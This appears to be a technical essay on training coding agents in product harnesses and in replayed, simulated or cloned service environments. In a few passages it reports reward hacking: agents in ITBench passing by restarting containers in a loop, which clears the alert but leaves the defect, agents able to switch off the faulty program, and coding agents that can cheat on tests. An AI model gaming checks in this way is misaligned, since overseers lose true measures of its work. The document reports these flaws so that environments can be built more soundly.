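Cursor chooses which tools to include in each training environment and how each tool behaves. In some environments, it checks the arguments of tool calls more strictly than the product does, to make the model more precise. For example, if a file-reading tool expects a line number and the model sends the word "forty", the product might repair the call so that the customer's work gets done. Repairing the call during training would teach the model that "forty" is an acceptable argument.

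This leniency can make training collapse. In *Arctic-SWE*, from the data company Snowflake, researchers repeatedly trained a four-billion-parameter model on 160 tasks that it could already solve some of the time. With a working recipe, the model should learn such a small set and retain what it learned, but training with one public recipe collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. The researchers then ended any rollout with a malformed or duplicated tool call and gave it zero reward. Reward climbed to 74.5% but began to collapse at the 42nd pass. The parser, the code that reads the model's output, was still repairing many bad calls before the check ran. When the researchers sent 13 malformed calls through four public training frameworks, most still ran. Once they checked the model's raw output instead, training stopped collapsing and reward stayed around 80%.

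Cursor also removes tools from some environments, which it says makes the model easier to steer. A model always trained with the same tools may call one that a customer has switched off.

A model trained with the right tools won't necessarily use them as customers would like. During training, Composer 2 sometimes fell back on the terminal for everything and ignored the other tools, so Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits. Cognition had the same problem with SWE-1.6, as Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. The model learned to search code with terminal commands because they were more expressive and solved tasks faster. In the product, users had to approve each command, sometimes every 10 to 20 seconds over a long session, and complex commands made it harder to see what the agent was doing. Presumably nobody had to approve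 anything in training, so the reward didn't account for the interruptions.

### Hints for single mistakes

One bad tool call in a long rollout barely affects the final reward. If the rollout scores above its group's average, the algorithm makes every action in the rollout more likely, including a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct a mistake at the turn where the model makes it. For example, the model might call a missing tool, receive the error "Tool not found", and carry on with valid calls. Cursor goes back to the turn with the bad call and inserts a short hint into the context, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. An extra training loss, applied only to that turn, moves the model's next-token probabilities without the hint (the student) towards its probabilities with the hint (the teacher), while ordinary reinforcement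 learning continues over the whole rollout.

The loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. One common form is:

loss = sum over options of [p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)]

Suppose that without the hint the model gives 70% probability to the missing tool, 20% to the right one and 10% to everything else, and that with the hint it gives 5%, 85% and 10%. The loss is about 1.56. If training moves the probabilities without the hint to 40%, 50% and 10%, the loss falls to about 0.57. The hint is absent when customers use the model, so training aims to make the model behave as if it were there.

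Cursor used the same method on coding style and communication. It hasn't published how often Composer 2.5 made these mistakes before and after this training, and it also changed other things. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 but trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. For some of them, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a codebase and then asked the model to rebuild it. In one rollout, the model used a leftover Python type-checking cache to work out the deleted function's signature. Such caches are normal on a developer's machine, so a more realistic training environment can also contain more clues to the answer.

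### How much of the gain comes from the harness

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, 17.1 points above Composer 1.5's 44.2%. Training in the product's harness may have contributed, but Cursor also trained the base model, Kimi K2.5, further on a large collection of mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning at a larger scale than before. Composer 1.5 probably trained on Cursor's tools too. If so, matching the harness explains little of the gain.

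The extra pretraining helps by itself. Cursor gave copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of it, then put each copy through a little supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward after the same number of steps.

Cursor's report also lists the scores other companies' models got in Cursor's harness beside the scores their developers published. A dash means that Cursor doesn't give both scores.

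| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's harness | SWE-bench Multilingual, developer's figure | Terminal-Bench, Cursor's harness | Terminal-Bench, developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8 | 76.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | – | – | 64.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| GLM-5 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
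| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 47.3 | 50.8 |

In eight of the nine pairs, the model scored 1.7 to 12.5 points lower in Cursor's harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, which is 8.6 points above what its base model, Kimi K2.5, scored in Cursor's harness but only 0.7 points above the score that Kimi K2.5's developer reported. Much of the training gain there may have come from the model getting used to Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, more than 10 points above both figures for Kimi K2.5, so that gain is harder to explain that way.

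Each pair differs in more than the harness. For SWE-bench, Cursor added only a line asking the model to solve the issue, with no instructions about tests, and other developers may have prompted more carefully. OpenAI's safety filters blocked five Terminal-Bench tasks for GPT-5.4, and Cursor scored these as failures. If Cursor used version 2.0 of the benchmark, which has 89 tasks, those failures could account for up to 5.6 points of the 8.6-point gap. Claude Opus 4.6 has two Terminal-Bench scores from outside Cursor's harness, 58.0% on the public leaderboard using Anthropic's Claude Code and 65.4% reported by Anthropic.

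Baronio and colleagues at Cognition tried to reproduce OpenAI's score for GPT-5.3 Codex on another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. They ran the model in three harnesses, including OpenAI's own, and the best result, 54.0%, was slightly below the published score. While preparing their tests, they also had to fix missing software dependencies, timeouts that worked differently in each harness, mistakes in collecting the agent's edits, and graders that ran out of memory. Any of these problems can affect a score as much as a modest change to the harness.

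Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, provides a more independent comparison in its index of coding agents, which the education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's Codex, and Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's command-line tool. When Artificial Analysis ran the other two models in Cursor's tool, both scored below Composer 2.5. That means Opus 4.7 lost more than 4 points and GPT-5.5 more than 2, although different reasoning settings could explain some of the drop. On these figures, Composer 2.5 is the best of the three for a customer who uses Cursor's tool, but a customer who is free to change tools would do better with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code or GPT-5.5 in Codex.

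### Cognition's models

Cognition has trained its models in its own harnesses since at least October 2025, when *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues) described the process. The company trained SWE-1.5 with reinforcement learning in Cascade, the harness of its Windsurf code editor. Staff then worked with the model, noticed problems, changed the tools and prompts, and trained it again in the changed harness. SWE-1.5 scored noticeably lower in other harnesses, partly because more of its tool calls failed. Teo and colleagues give no figures for the drop, and add that a model tuned for one of those harnesses could do as well there or better.

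A new model can also make the harness out of date. SWE-1.5 produced up to 950 tokens per second, so delays that nobody had noticed with slower models took up most of the waiting time. Cognition rewrote the parts of Windsurf that check code and run commands, which saved up to two seconds per step.

SWE-check is a model that looks for bugs in a developer's latest changes. To train it, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, copied Windsurf's tools into the training sandbox. Staff who tried an early version complained that it kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The model had no efficient tool for this, so the team added lookup tools to both Windsurf and the training sandbox, then retrained the model so that it could practice using them.

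The team also built its reward from how people used the product. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that the model reports. The usual way to combine them is:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Early versions used β = 1 and annoyed staff with false alarms, so the team switched to β = 0.5, which puts more emphasis on precision. But F_β describes a whole set of code changes, while training needs a reward for each rollout, and averaging each rollout's own F_β gives a different number. The team therefore approximated F_β with a straight line near the model's starting performance, which gave a reward of ½P + R for each rollout. The slopes of F_β for precision and recall are in the ratio R² to β²P², so giving recall twice the weight of precision implies that the model started with recall at only about 35% of its precision. At that point,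 finding more bugs was the quicker way to improve F_β, even though β = 0.5 favors precision.

Once the model was good at finding bugs, the team added a penalty for slow answers in a shorter training phase. The team had measured how long staff waited before switching away from SWE-check, and made the penalty grow with the share of people who would have switched away by then. Training for both bug-finding and speed from the start produced a model that answered quickly but missed real bugs.

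On held-out tasks from the team's data pipeline, training closed the F1 (β = 1) gap to Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.09 to 0. On bugs from Cognition's codebase, a test closer to real use, the gap only narrowed from 0.49 to 0.29. Feng and colleagues expect better training data to narrow the remaining gap. This is plausible because the model had the product's tools in both tests and only the bugs differed.

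Later SWE models are larger. Cognition reports how much each one improved over the model it started from, measured on Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1 Main.

| Model | Base model | Base score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 (July 2026) | Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| SWE-2 (September 2026) | Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| SWE-2 Flash (November 2026) | Inkling-Small | 21.5% | 45.5% |

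In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) take their result as evidence that further reinforcement learning can still add a lot to a model that has already had plenty of it. They made training more stable and improved the tasks, among other changes, so the gain has several possible causes. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists three times as many training environments and a new reward. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes an additional training stage before reinforcement learning, so the harness's effect is as hard to isolate as it is for Composer 2. If Cognition ran the base models in its own harness, part of each gain could also come from the models becoming familiar with it.

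SWE-2's new reward makes cost, a product concern, part of training. The reward is R = S − λ_e × C, where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the rollout, and λ_e sets how much cost matters at effort level e. If λ_e were 0.1 per dollar, a successful rollout that cost $2 would earn 0.8. Users had complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much before making simple changes. According to Cognition, the median FrontierCode run took 48 steps to reach the first real edit with SWE-1.7 and 18 with SWE-2 at medium effort.

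### Changing the harness during training

Cognition's cycle of adjusting the harness and retraining depends on staff noticing problems. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) automates this cycle with a method called HarnessAdapt-RL and reports a controlled comparison. The team trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 1,058 coding tasks, starting from a basic harness with only a command line. Periodically, a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the small model's rollouts and proposed new tools or hooks. A hook is code that runs automatically at certain points and sends the agent a message.

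For example, the small model ran fewer tests as training went on, although it had a testing tool and received reminders. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the tool that prepares the final edit so that it ran the related tests automatically, and added a hook that reported failures.

The researchers kept a proposal only if it raised the pass rate or the share of rollouts that training could use, without lowering the other. The usable share falls when every rollout in a group succeeds. They rejected one hook, which asked the model to check its work against the task, because it raised the pass rate by 2.7% but cut the usable share by 7.0%.

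The full method averaged 44.9% on three versions of SWE-bench, compared with 35.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning in the basic harness, which had twice as many rollouts for training. The method also gave the model written advice during training and removed it afterwards. To separate the effects, the researchers took two trained models that had both received the advice, one trained in the basic harness and the other while its harness evolved. They tested each in both harnesses without changing its weights. The averages over the three benchmarks are:

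| | Tested in the basic harness | Tested in the evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the basic harness | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| Trained in the evolving harness | 39.1% | 44.9% |

Switching to the better harness added 3.2 points for a model that had never used it and 5.7 points for the model that had trained with it. The 2.5-point difference is the best available estimate of the gain from training a model in the harness it will use, and it is smaller than the gain from the new tools alone. The model trained in the evolving harness lost up to 7.7 points on one benchmark when it went back to the basic harness, but it still did slightly better there than the model trained only in the basic harness. In this case, fitting the model to one harness didn't make it worse in the other.

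These results come from one small model, one kind of task and a single training run per method, so a 2.5-point difference could easily change in another run. A larger model may already do much of what the new tools do without them. No company has published this comparison for a commercial agent, presumably because it would need two full training runs with the same base model, tasks and budget.

In one variant, the written advice nearly gave away the answer by naming the functions and variables to change. The model succeeded more often in training, but once the advice was removed it averaged 32.7%, below ordinary reinforcement learning, because it had had less practice at finding the faulty code. Advice that explained the type of repair without naming any code raised the average to 38.3%. Cursor's hints should avoid this problem because the model completes the rollout without them, and each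 hint affects only the loss for a single turn.

### When the harness changes after training

Companies change a product's harness more often than they can train a large model, so every matched model eventually runs in software it didn't train in. How much this hurts performance seems to depend on the change. Mu and colleagues found that reordering a few fields in the text their small model read ruined its performance, although the task was no harder. The tools that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote helped even a model that had never seen them, probably because they fixed problems that such models often have, like commands that failed because of a misplaced quotation mark. A company may therefore be able to ship a change immediately if it removes a known difficulty, but it needs to test a change of format with the current model first.

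Tools can also remain useful after the model is replaced. Tang, Tao and colleagues trained a new copy of the base model with the finished harness, and it came within one point of the original on every benchmark. A harness developed before training, by studying only the untrained model, gave worse results. A company that moves to a new base model could probably keep most of its tools, but it should recheck those that exist only to make up for the old model's weaknesses.

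Before replacing a harness, a team can repeat Mu and colleagues' comparison, giving the agent the same amount of further training in each version. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks in the old harness and 57% in the new one, and that a short period of further training in the new harness raises its success rate to 64%. If the same training in the old harness would have raised it to 62%, the new harness improves the success rate by only 2 points, rather than the 4 points suggested by comparing 64% with the original 60%. The team has to weigh those 2 points against the weeks in which customers would have the 57% version.

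## Replaying recorded service traffic

A copy of the product's harness gives the agent in the payment-retry task the right tools, but something still has to answer its query about the failed charge. Calling the real payments service from thousands of rollouts would be slow and could charge real cards. The simplest substitute is record and replay, which answers queries with the service's recorded responses.

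### From a real call to a stored answer

The team first chooses whether to record at the network boundary or the tool boundary. At the network boundary, a proxy stores every web request and response, including those from programs that the agent starts. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) recorded browsing sessions this way at Apple. At the tool boundary, the harness stores only the agent's own tool calls and their results, as *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did for calls to public look-up tools.

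In the payment retry, the recorded request fetches all attempts to collect one charge and includes an access token, the time and a request number. The response lists three attempts with the same key and the same refusal. Before storing the request and response, the team removes the token, which replay doesn't need, and cleans out private data as it would for any session, using the same pseudonyms as the error logs that the agent reads.

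The time and the request number change with every call, so the team has to leave them out of the comparison. Kar and colleagues automated the search for such fields. An agent browses a site while the system records the traffic. The system then plays the session back, finds the requests that match no recorded request, and compares each with the most similar recorded one to see which fields changed. It uses these differences to write rules for that site. The researchers tested the rules with the network cut off and kept only the sessions in which the agent could still finish its task, which left 15,600 recorded environments.

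Ignoring a field can also be a mistake. The payment key looks like another random identifier, but it determines what the service does. If a matching rule ignored it, a charge with a new key would match the recorded refusal, and the correct fix would appear to fail. A team can catch this mistake by testing pairs of requests that should get different answers.

Some systems also accept near matches. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-Agent*, trained search agents at Salesforce on stored tool results. For each new query, their system returns the result of the most similar stored query if the similarity score exceeds 0.75 out of 1. This works for web searches, where two phrasings of a question should find the same pages. It would be dangerous for payments, because "charge 1041" and "charge 1014" are almost identical as text but may belong to different customers.

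### Replay for testing and replay for training

Replay is established practice in software testing. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's recorded run into a repeatable script. It lists earlier examples of replay, such as the rr debugger and the "cassettes" of recorded web responses that programmers use in tests. *Chronicle* (2026) applies the idea to agent regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. It records every model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then run some of these live, such as the model with a new prompt, and replay the rest from the record. *AgentReplay* (2026) describes replaying an entire run, including the agent's choices, to compare the systems that serve models.

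Replay's long success in regression testing is little evidence that it will work for training. In a regression test, a request that matches no recording is useful because it shows that the program now behaves differently. Training depends on rollouts that differ from one another, and some will include requests that nobody recorded.

Kar and colleagues trace training on recorded traffic to *World of Bits*, a 2017 project that used stored web traffic to build offline approximations of websites, though only for simple tasks.

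### How soon a rollout leaves the record

If each call has a 0.98 chance of matching a stored request, a rollout of 50 calls stays on record throughout with a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. At 0.995 per call, the figure is about 78%. For nine rollouts in ten to stay on record, each call would need to match about 99.8% of the time. Short rollouts are much more forgiving:

| Chance that each call matches | 3 calls | 6 calls | 50 calls |
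|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 94% | 89% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 78% |

The formula assumes that misses are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because an agent that takes an unrecorded step tends to follow it with others. More rollouts would then finish without a miss than the table suggests, but the rest would each have many more misses.

Measured match rates can be far lower than 98%. Lu and colleagues counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls during tests of a four-billion-parameter model. Stored responses answered 51.5% of the calls. A language model wrote new responses for another 13.8%, which differed from recorded calls only in a minor detail, such as the file format requested. The remaining 34.7% got an error. The reference solutions averaged only three calls, but a small model also makes many calls that no good solution would need.

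A team can raise the match rate by collecting the missed requests that only read data, sending them to the real service under supervision, and adding the responses to the record. Going from 98% to 99.5% requires eliminating three out of four misses. The team would have to repeat this during training because the model's behaviour keeps changing. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebAnything* that replay covers only interactions within the captured content, and rebuild websites as working copies instead.

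### When the agent changes something

The second problem is that a stored answer can't reflect a change the agent has just made, and a larger record doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent fixes the charge client, retries the payment and looks up the charge again. The replay system returns the same three refusals. The agent may conclude that its correct fix failed and undo it.

*Chronicle* partly addresses this by numbering repeated calls, so that the second lookup gets the second recorded response. That works in a regression test, where the calls usually come in the same order. In training, an agent that looked up the charge twice before retrying it could get a response showing that the customer had paid before any payment took place. *Chronicle*'s replay is faithful only when a response depends on the recorded input alone. This isn't true of calls that read a clock or a database, and most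 business services read a database.

*Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury et al., 2026) found the same weakness in SynthAgent, an earlier training system that stores one fixed response per call for each task. If the agent reads a record, changes it and reads it again, the second read still returns the original record.

Researchers who train on replayed responses mostly avoid services like the payments service, which keeps state and needs a login. Lu and colleagues used only tools that keep no state, need no login, have clear input formats and do something non-trivial. Only 240 of about 3,000 tool servers qualified, partly because most of the others offered no tools at all. Kar and colleagues call their recorded sites static snapshots, and had a coding agent build artificial websites for tasks that change something. *MintAct* (2026), which presents an agent that operates websites and other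 software, describes both kinds of site but takes its 10,000 reinforcement learning tasks for the web from the artificial ones. A team that needs the payments service to accept and store a new charge has to build a working imitation.

### Four responses to a missing record

| Response | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | Simple, and invents nothing | The agent learns that a valid action doesn't work |
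| End the rollout | No false information enters the rest of the rollout | Training favours paths that somebody recorded |
| Call the live service, reading only | The answer is real | It may contradict the record, and it may expose private data |
| Have a language model write the answer | The rollout can continue | The answer may be plausible and wrong |

Lu and colleagues return an error when a call differs in meaning from every recorded call. They built each task from recorded calls, so at least one recorded path always leads to the answer. They argue that the errors seldom penalise good behaviour, because 66.8% of calls in failed rollouts differed substantially from the recorded calls, compared with 13.8% in successful ones. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a rollout in which the system rejected a valid but unrecorded approach would be more likely to fail, and would then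 count as evidence that unrecorded calls are bad. In the payment retry, an error for the fresh key would discourage the correct fix. A message such as "no recording available" would mislead the agent less than an imitation of a service failure, though customers' agents would never see such a message.

If the team ends the rollout, it has to decide what score to give. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed on recorded paths, one fails, and one takes a valid path that leaves the record. If each rollout's weight is its score minus the group average, scoring the last one as zero gives it a weight of −0.5, the same as the failure. Dropping it from the group raises the average to about 0.67, so the successes get +0.33, the failure gets −0.67 and the unrecorded path gets no weight. Dropping is fairer, but training still reinforces only the recorded paths.

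*StableToolBench* (2024), a benchmark for tool use, combines several of these responses. Its server first looks for a stored answer, then calls the real service, and has a language model simulate an answer only if the real service is unavailable. It saves every answer, including simulated ones, so later runs get the same result. For the payment retry, even a read-only call to the real service could return an answer that contradicts the recorded refusals, because the customer may have paid with another card by the time of training.

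### Answers written by a language model

A simulated service has to be consistent across rollouts. If two rollouts make the same call and the simulator returns "paid" to one and "refused" to the other, their rewards will differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. To prevent this, the simulator in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) retrieves similar past calls and their answers before it writes a new answer. It must still distinguish a repeated call from the same call made after something has changed, or it will have the same problem as SynthAgent.

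*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately seven leading models simulate services. In each of 400 test cases, the model received the service's current data, a tool's code and one call to that tool. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the data, and the researchers ran the real code to check both. When the call changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 97% of the time. When it changed something, they got the data entirely right in 10% to 23% of cases. With five or more changes, the rate was 2.7% to 12%.

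When a request involved changes to the data, GLM-5 wrote the exact reply in 81.7% of cases but updated the data correctly in only 21.3%. A simulated payments service could therefore answer "charge accepted" but fail to mark the order as paid, and the agent would not see the error until a later lookup.

The test is strict in some ways. A single wrong field counts as a failure, even a timestamp that the model couldn't have known, and the main results come from models with extended reasoning switched off. But the models had the tool's source code, which a team imitating an outside payments company wouldn't have. A four-billion-parameter model trained as a specialised simulator did slightly better, getting the data right in 45.3% of all cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven. A team with a large record could train its own simulator on it, as *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) did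 with about 110,000 samples of real service use.

Simulated errors also tend to lose detail. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 real interactions, half of them failures. A baseline simulator returned generic error messages instead of the service's own codes and formats. Simulated tools written as code scored about three times as high on text similarity. An agent trained on generic error messages gets no practice in distinguishing specific failures, such as a declined card and a reused key.

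*EnvSimBench* measures the simulators and doesn't test what agents learn from their mistakes. Studies that train agents on simulated answers report gains anyway:

- Lee and colleagues had one strong model both solve invented tasks and play the services, then fine-tuned smaller models on 13,500 of the resulting sessions. Scores rose by up to 50.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark whose services run as real code and which the models hadn't trained on.
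- *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) reports that success on AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, rose from 0% to 9% after training only on simulated screens.
- *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) presents DreamGym, in which a model seeded with real recorded data generates the agent's experience. Its authors claim that it matched training in real environments where that was possible.

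These results suggest that agents can learn general habits, such as checking a result before moving on, from imperfect answers, but they don't show that agents learn the right facts about a particular service. The simulator in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) is prompted to reuse results from a reference conversation where it can, and otherwise to generate reasonable ones. In the payment retry, a reasonable answer would be wrong, because the service repeats its old refusal without trying the card, which the engineer didn't expect. A model that assumed the service would try the card again would let the second attempt succeed, and the agent would learn that a longer delay fixes the problem. Lee and colleagues also give their simulator the agent's task with every call, which helps it stay coherent but could also lead it to supply whatever answer the task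 seems to expect.

### What training on replayed responses has achieved

Little has been published on using replay to train agents. The three studies with the clearest results replayed web pages, web searches and public look-up tools, and none used a company's own recorded service traffic.

| Study | What the agents learned from | Before | After | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (8 billion parameters) | Stored search results | 36.6% | 46.3% | 48.7% with live tools |
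| Lu and colleagues (4 billion) | Stored and simulated tool results | 28.1% | 41.5% | 38.5% with supervised fine-tuning |
| Kar and colleagues (8 billion) | Recorded websites | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% with artificial websites |

Only Peng and colleagues compared replay directly with live calls. Averaged over six benchmarks, replay produced about 81% of the gain from live calls. It did slightly better than live calls on one benchmark and clearly worse on the team's own test, scoring 15.2% compared with 20.8% for live calls. Their agents could take at most six steps and only looked things up, so most rollouts had little opportunity to make calls that weren't in the recording, and none needed a stored answer to change. The recording came from the team's data creation and earlier training runs, so the live calls had already been paid for.

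Lu and colleagues tested their model in the same replay system they had trained it in, which could inflate the result. But the model also improved on outside benchmarks, including from 40% to 60% on file-handling tasks with real tools, so it probably learned more than the contents of the recording. Building the dataset cost about $47,000, or $9 per task.

Kar and colleagues' scores come from a benchmark on live websites, and part of each gain probably came from supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Training on recorded sites helped, but training on artificial ones helped more on most tests. The exception was a shopping benchmark, where recorded sites led by 35.8% to 34.2%, a difference small enough to be noise. Early attempts to mix the two kinds didn't improve results further.

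## Building clones of company systems

An agent that fixes the shop's charge client has to test the fix by sending a charge with a new key, then checking that the charge is accepted and the order is marked as paid. Recorded responses don't allow this, so the team needs a system that the agent can change and the team can reset. The team can run a second copy of the shop's real software (a staging clone), write an imitation of an outside service (a digital twin), or invent a company with several connected applications.

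| | Staging clone | Digital twin | Simulated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from | The company's own code and masked data | A service's documentation and client libraries | Invented applications, people and records |
| Reset | Restore the database, clear queues and caches | Restart the program from a starting file | Reload the starting database |
| Main cost | Running the whole system many times over | Finding and fixing differences from the original | Writing the applications, tasks and checks |
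| Typical error | Too little traffic, and data that is too tidy | Accepting requests that the real service refuses | Leaving out the awkward parts of real work |

### Running the company's own software

To build a staging clone, the shop deploys the same release of its software on a separate network and loads a masked copy of its database. Pseudonyms have to be consistent, as in a cleaned session, and pass the software's own checks. For example, card numbers end in a check digit, so the shop's code would reject most random replacements, and the agent would get errors caused by the masking. Teams usually shrink the database too. If the shop sampled 1% of customers and 1% of orders independently, about 99% of the sampled orders would belong to missing customers. Picking the customers first and then keeping all their orders avoids this.

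The team then blocks each of the clone's outgoing connections or redirects it to an imitation of the outside service. Otherwise, a clone that inherits production settings could email real customers or charge real cards.

Restoring the database doesn't fully reset a clone. For example, a message left in a queue by one rollout could mark the next rollout's order as paid. A snapshot of the whole machine, like those Cursor takes, captures everything at once, but many systems don't fit on one machine. Separate clones also use a lot of memory. If each needs 30 gigabytes, 500 simultaneous rollouts need 15 terabytes. Sharing one clone among many rollouts uses less memory, but the agents can then interfere with each other.

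A clone also gets less traffic than the real system, so it can miss faults that appear only under load. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that keep online services running, includes one such fault. In a hotel-booking application, connections time out after 50 milliseconds, with up to 30 retries. At 3,000 requests per second, a brief shortage of processor time makes many requests time out together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage has passed. An agent that tested a new payment retry in an idle clone would not see this failure.

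SREGym has 90 such problems. It runs real infrastructure software with open-source applications, simulates their users, and breaks something, such as a network port setting. The agent submits a diagnosis, which a model grades with nine yes-or-no questions, and then attempts a repair, which code checks on the live system. Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs, and in 53.7% when the benchmark added unrelated disturbances. On 13 problems with faults that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as failing disks, it got both right in 28.2% of runs without disturbances.

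Clark and colleagues also list mistakes in two earlier environments of this kind, AIOpsLab and ITBench. *RIVA* (2026), a study of configuration errors, describes AIOpsLab as a Microsoft Research framework that deploys cloud software, injects faults, generates traffic and records the results. In both environments, the agent can find the program that causes the fault and switch it off. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, an agent can pass by restarting containers in a loop, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. Clark and colleagues developed a competing benchmark, but their criticisms are specific enough to check. Such a flaw would do more damage in training than in a test, because an agent trained with reinforcement learning would find the restart loop and be rewarded for using it.

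So far, researchers have mainly used these environments to test agents. Clark and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a next step for SREGym. *AOI* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on signals from successful and failed troubleshooting runs and evaluated it on AIOpsLab, where it came close to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Training on the real system in test accounts

A company that owns the software can train on the real system in separate accounts instead of building a clone. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained its agent this way on the website where Alibaba Cloud's customers manage their servers and databases. The agent follows a page of documentation step by step to check that the instructions still work.

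Many of these tasks depend on existing resources. For example, an agent can't cancel a server subscription in an empty account. For more than 4,000 documents, the team had a model write code that creates the necessary resources, verifies them and deletes them afterwards to reset the account. On tasks involving servers, the success rate was 33.81% in empty accounts and 84.39% in prepared ones. Without that preparation, many failures would have come from missing resources, so training on them would not have taught the agent about its own mistakes.

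Rong and colleagues based the reward on the cloud's audit log where a logged event could prove success. Otherwise they used two model judges and dropped any rollout on which the judges disagreed. On 308 rollouts labelled by experts, the pair was right 96.7% of the time, while a single judge was right 91.9% of the time. The trained 32-billion-parameter model succeeded on 63.52% of 278 tasks, compared with 43.28% for its base model and 65.34% for the best commercial model. Supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning probably accounted for part of the gain, since it raised accuracy on single steps from 83.00% to 92.75%.

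This method uses the real service's behaviour, but also incurs its delays, quotas and charges. The shop could do the same only if the payments company offered test accounts that allowed enough requests.

### Writing an imitation from the documentation

The shop can't run a staging clone of the payments company's service because it doesn't have the source code, but it can write a digital twin. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes twins of six workplace services: Okta (which handles logins), Jira (a task tracker), Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. StrongDM was building software that manages people's permissions across such services, and needed to test it at higher volumes than the real services allow. With the twins, it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

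Willison (2026) visited StrongDM's three-person AI team and describes its method in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. The team gave a service's public documentation to coding agents, which wrote a twin, a self-contained program that answers the same requests, and then a simple user interface. The team aimed for 100% compatibility with the most popular public client libraries, the code that other programmers use to call the service. If a Slack library works unchanged with the twin, the twin handles at least the requests the library makes. The team then compared each twin with the live service until it stopped finding differences.

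The team had working twins about three months after it formed. StrongDM recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on model use, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. That covers all of the team's software, not only the twins. StrongDM uses the twins for testing, partly because coding agents can cheat on ordinary tests. It doesn't describe training a model in them or report how often they differ from the originals.

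For an academic prototype described in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write imitations of Amazon's cloud services from their documentation. When the model wrote the code directly, the imitations' answers matched the real cloud's in only 3 of 12 test sequences. One imitation reported success when asked to start a machine that was already running, whereas the real service returns an error.

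The researchers then restricted the model to describing each resource as a state machine, which lists the stored values, the requests that may change them, and the conditions each request must meet. A public internet address, for example, stores its region and the network device attached to it. A device can be attached only if it is in the same region as the address, and the address can be deleted only if nothing is attached to it. A hand-written interpreter runs these descriptions, and automatic checks reject obvious faults, such as a read request that changes a stored value. This version matched in 11 of the 12 sequences.

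Twelve sequences are too few to establish a rate, but the direct version did worst on those that update stored data, matching in none of the four. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest using such twins as a "gym" for training agents, but they didn't train any.

Handwritten imitations are often incomplete. Moto, a widely used imitation of Amazon's services, covers 177 of the 571 types of request that Amazon's main computing service accepts. According to its documentation, cloudemu, a smaller open-source project, has no scheduler, so an application that an agent deploys there stays "pending" forever. That is fine for testing whether a program sends the right request, but an agent trained there would learn that waiting for a deployment is pointless.

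For the payment retry, the twin needs a record of each charge, marked as unpaid, refused or paid, and a table linking each key to the first response returned for it. When a request carries a known key, the twin returns the stored response. When the key is new, the twin tries an invented card, stores the result and updates the charge. The documentation may not specify whether the service stores refusals as well as successes, or how long it remembers a key. A twin that stored only successes would behave correctly in most tests but would not reproduce the engineer's bug.

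### Inventing a whole company

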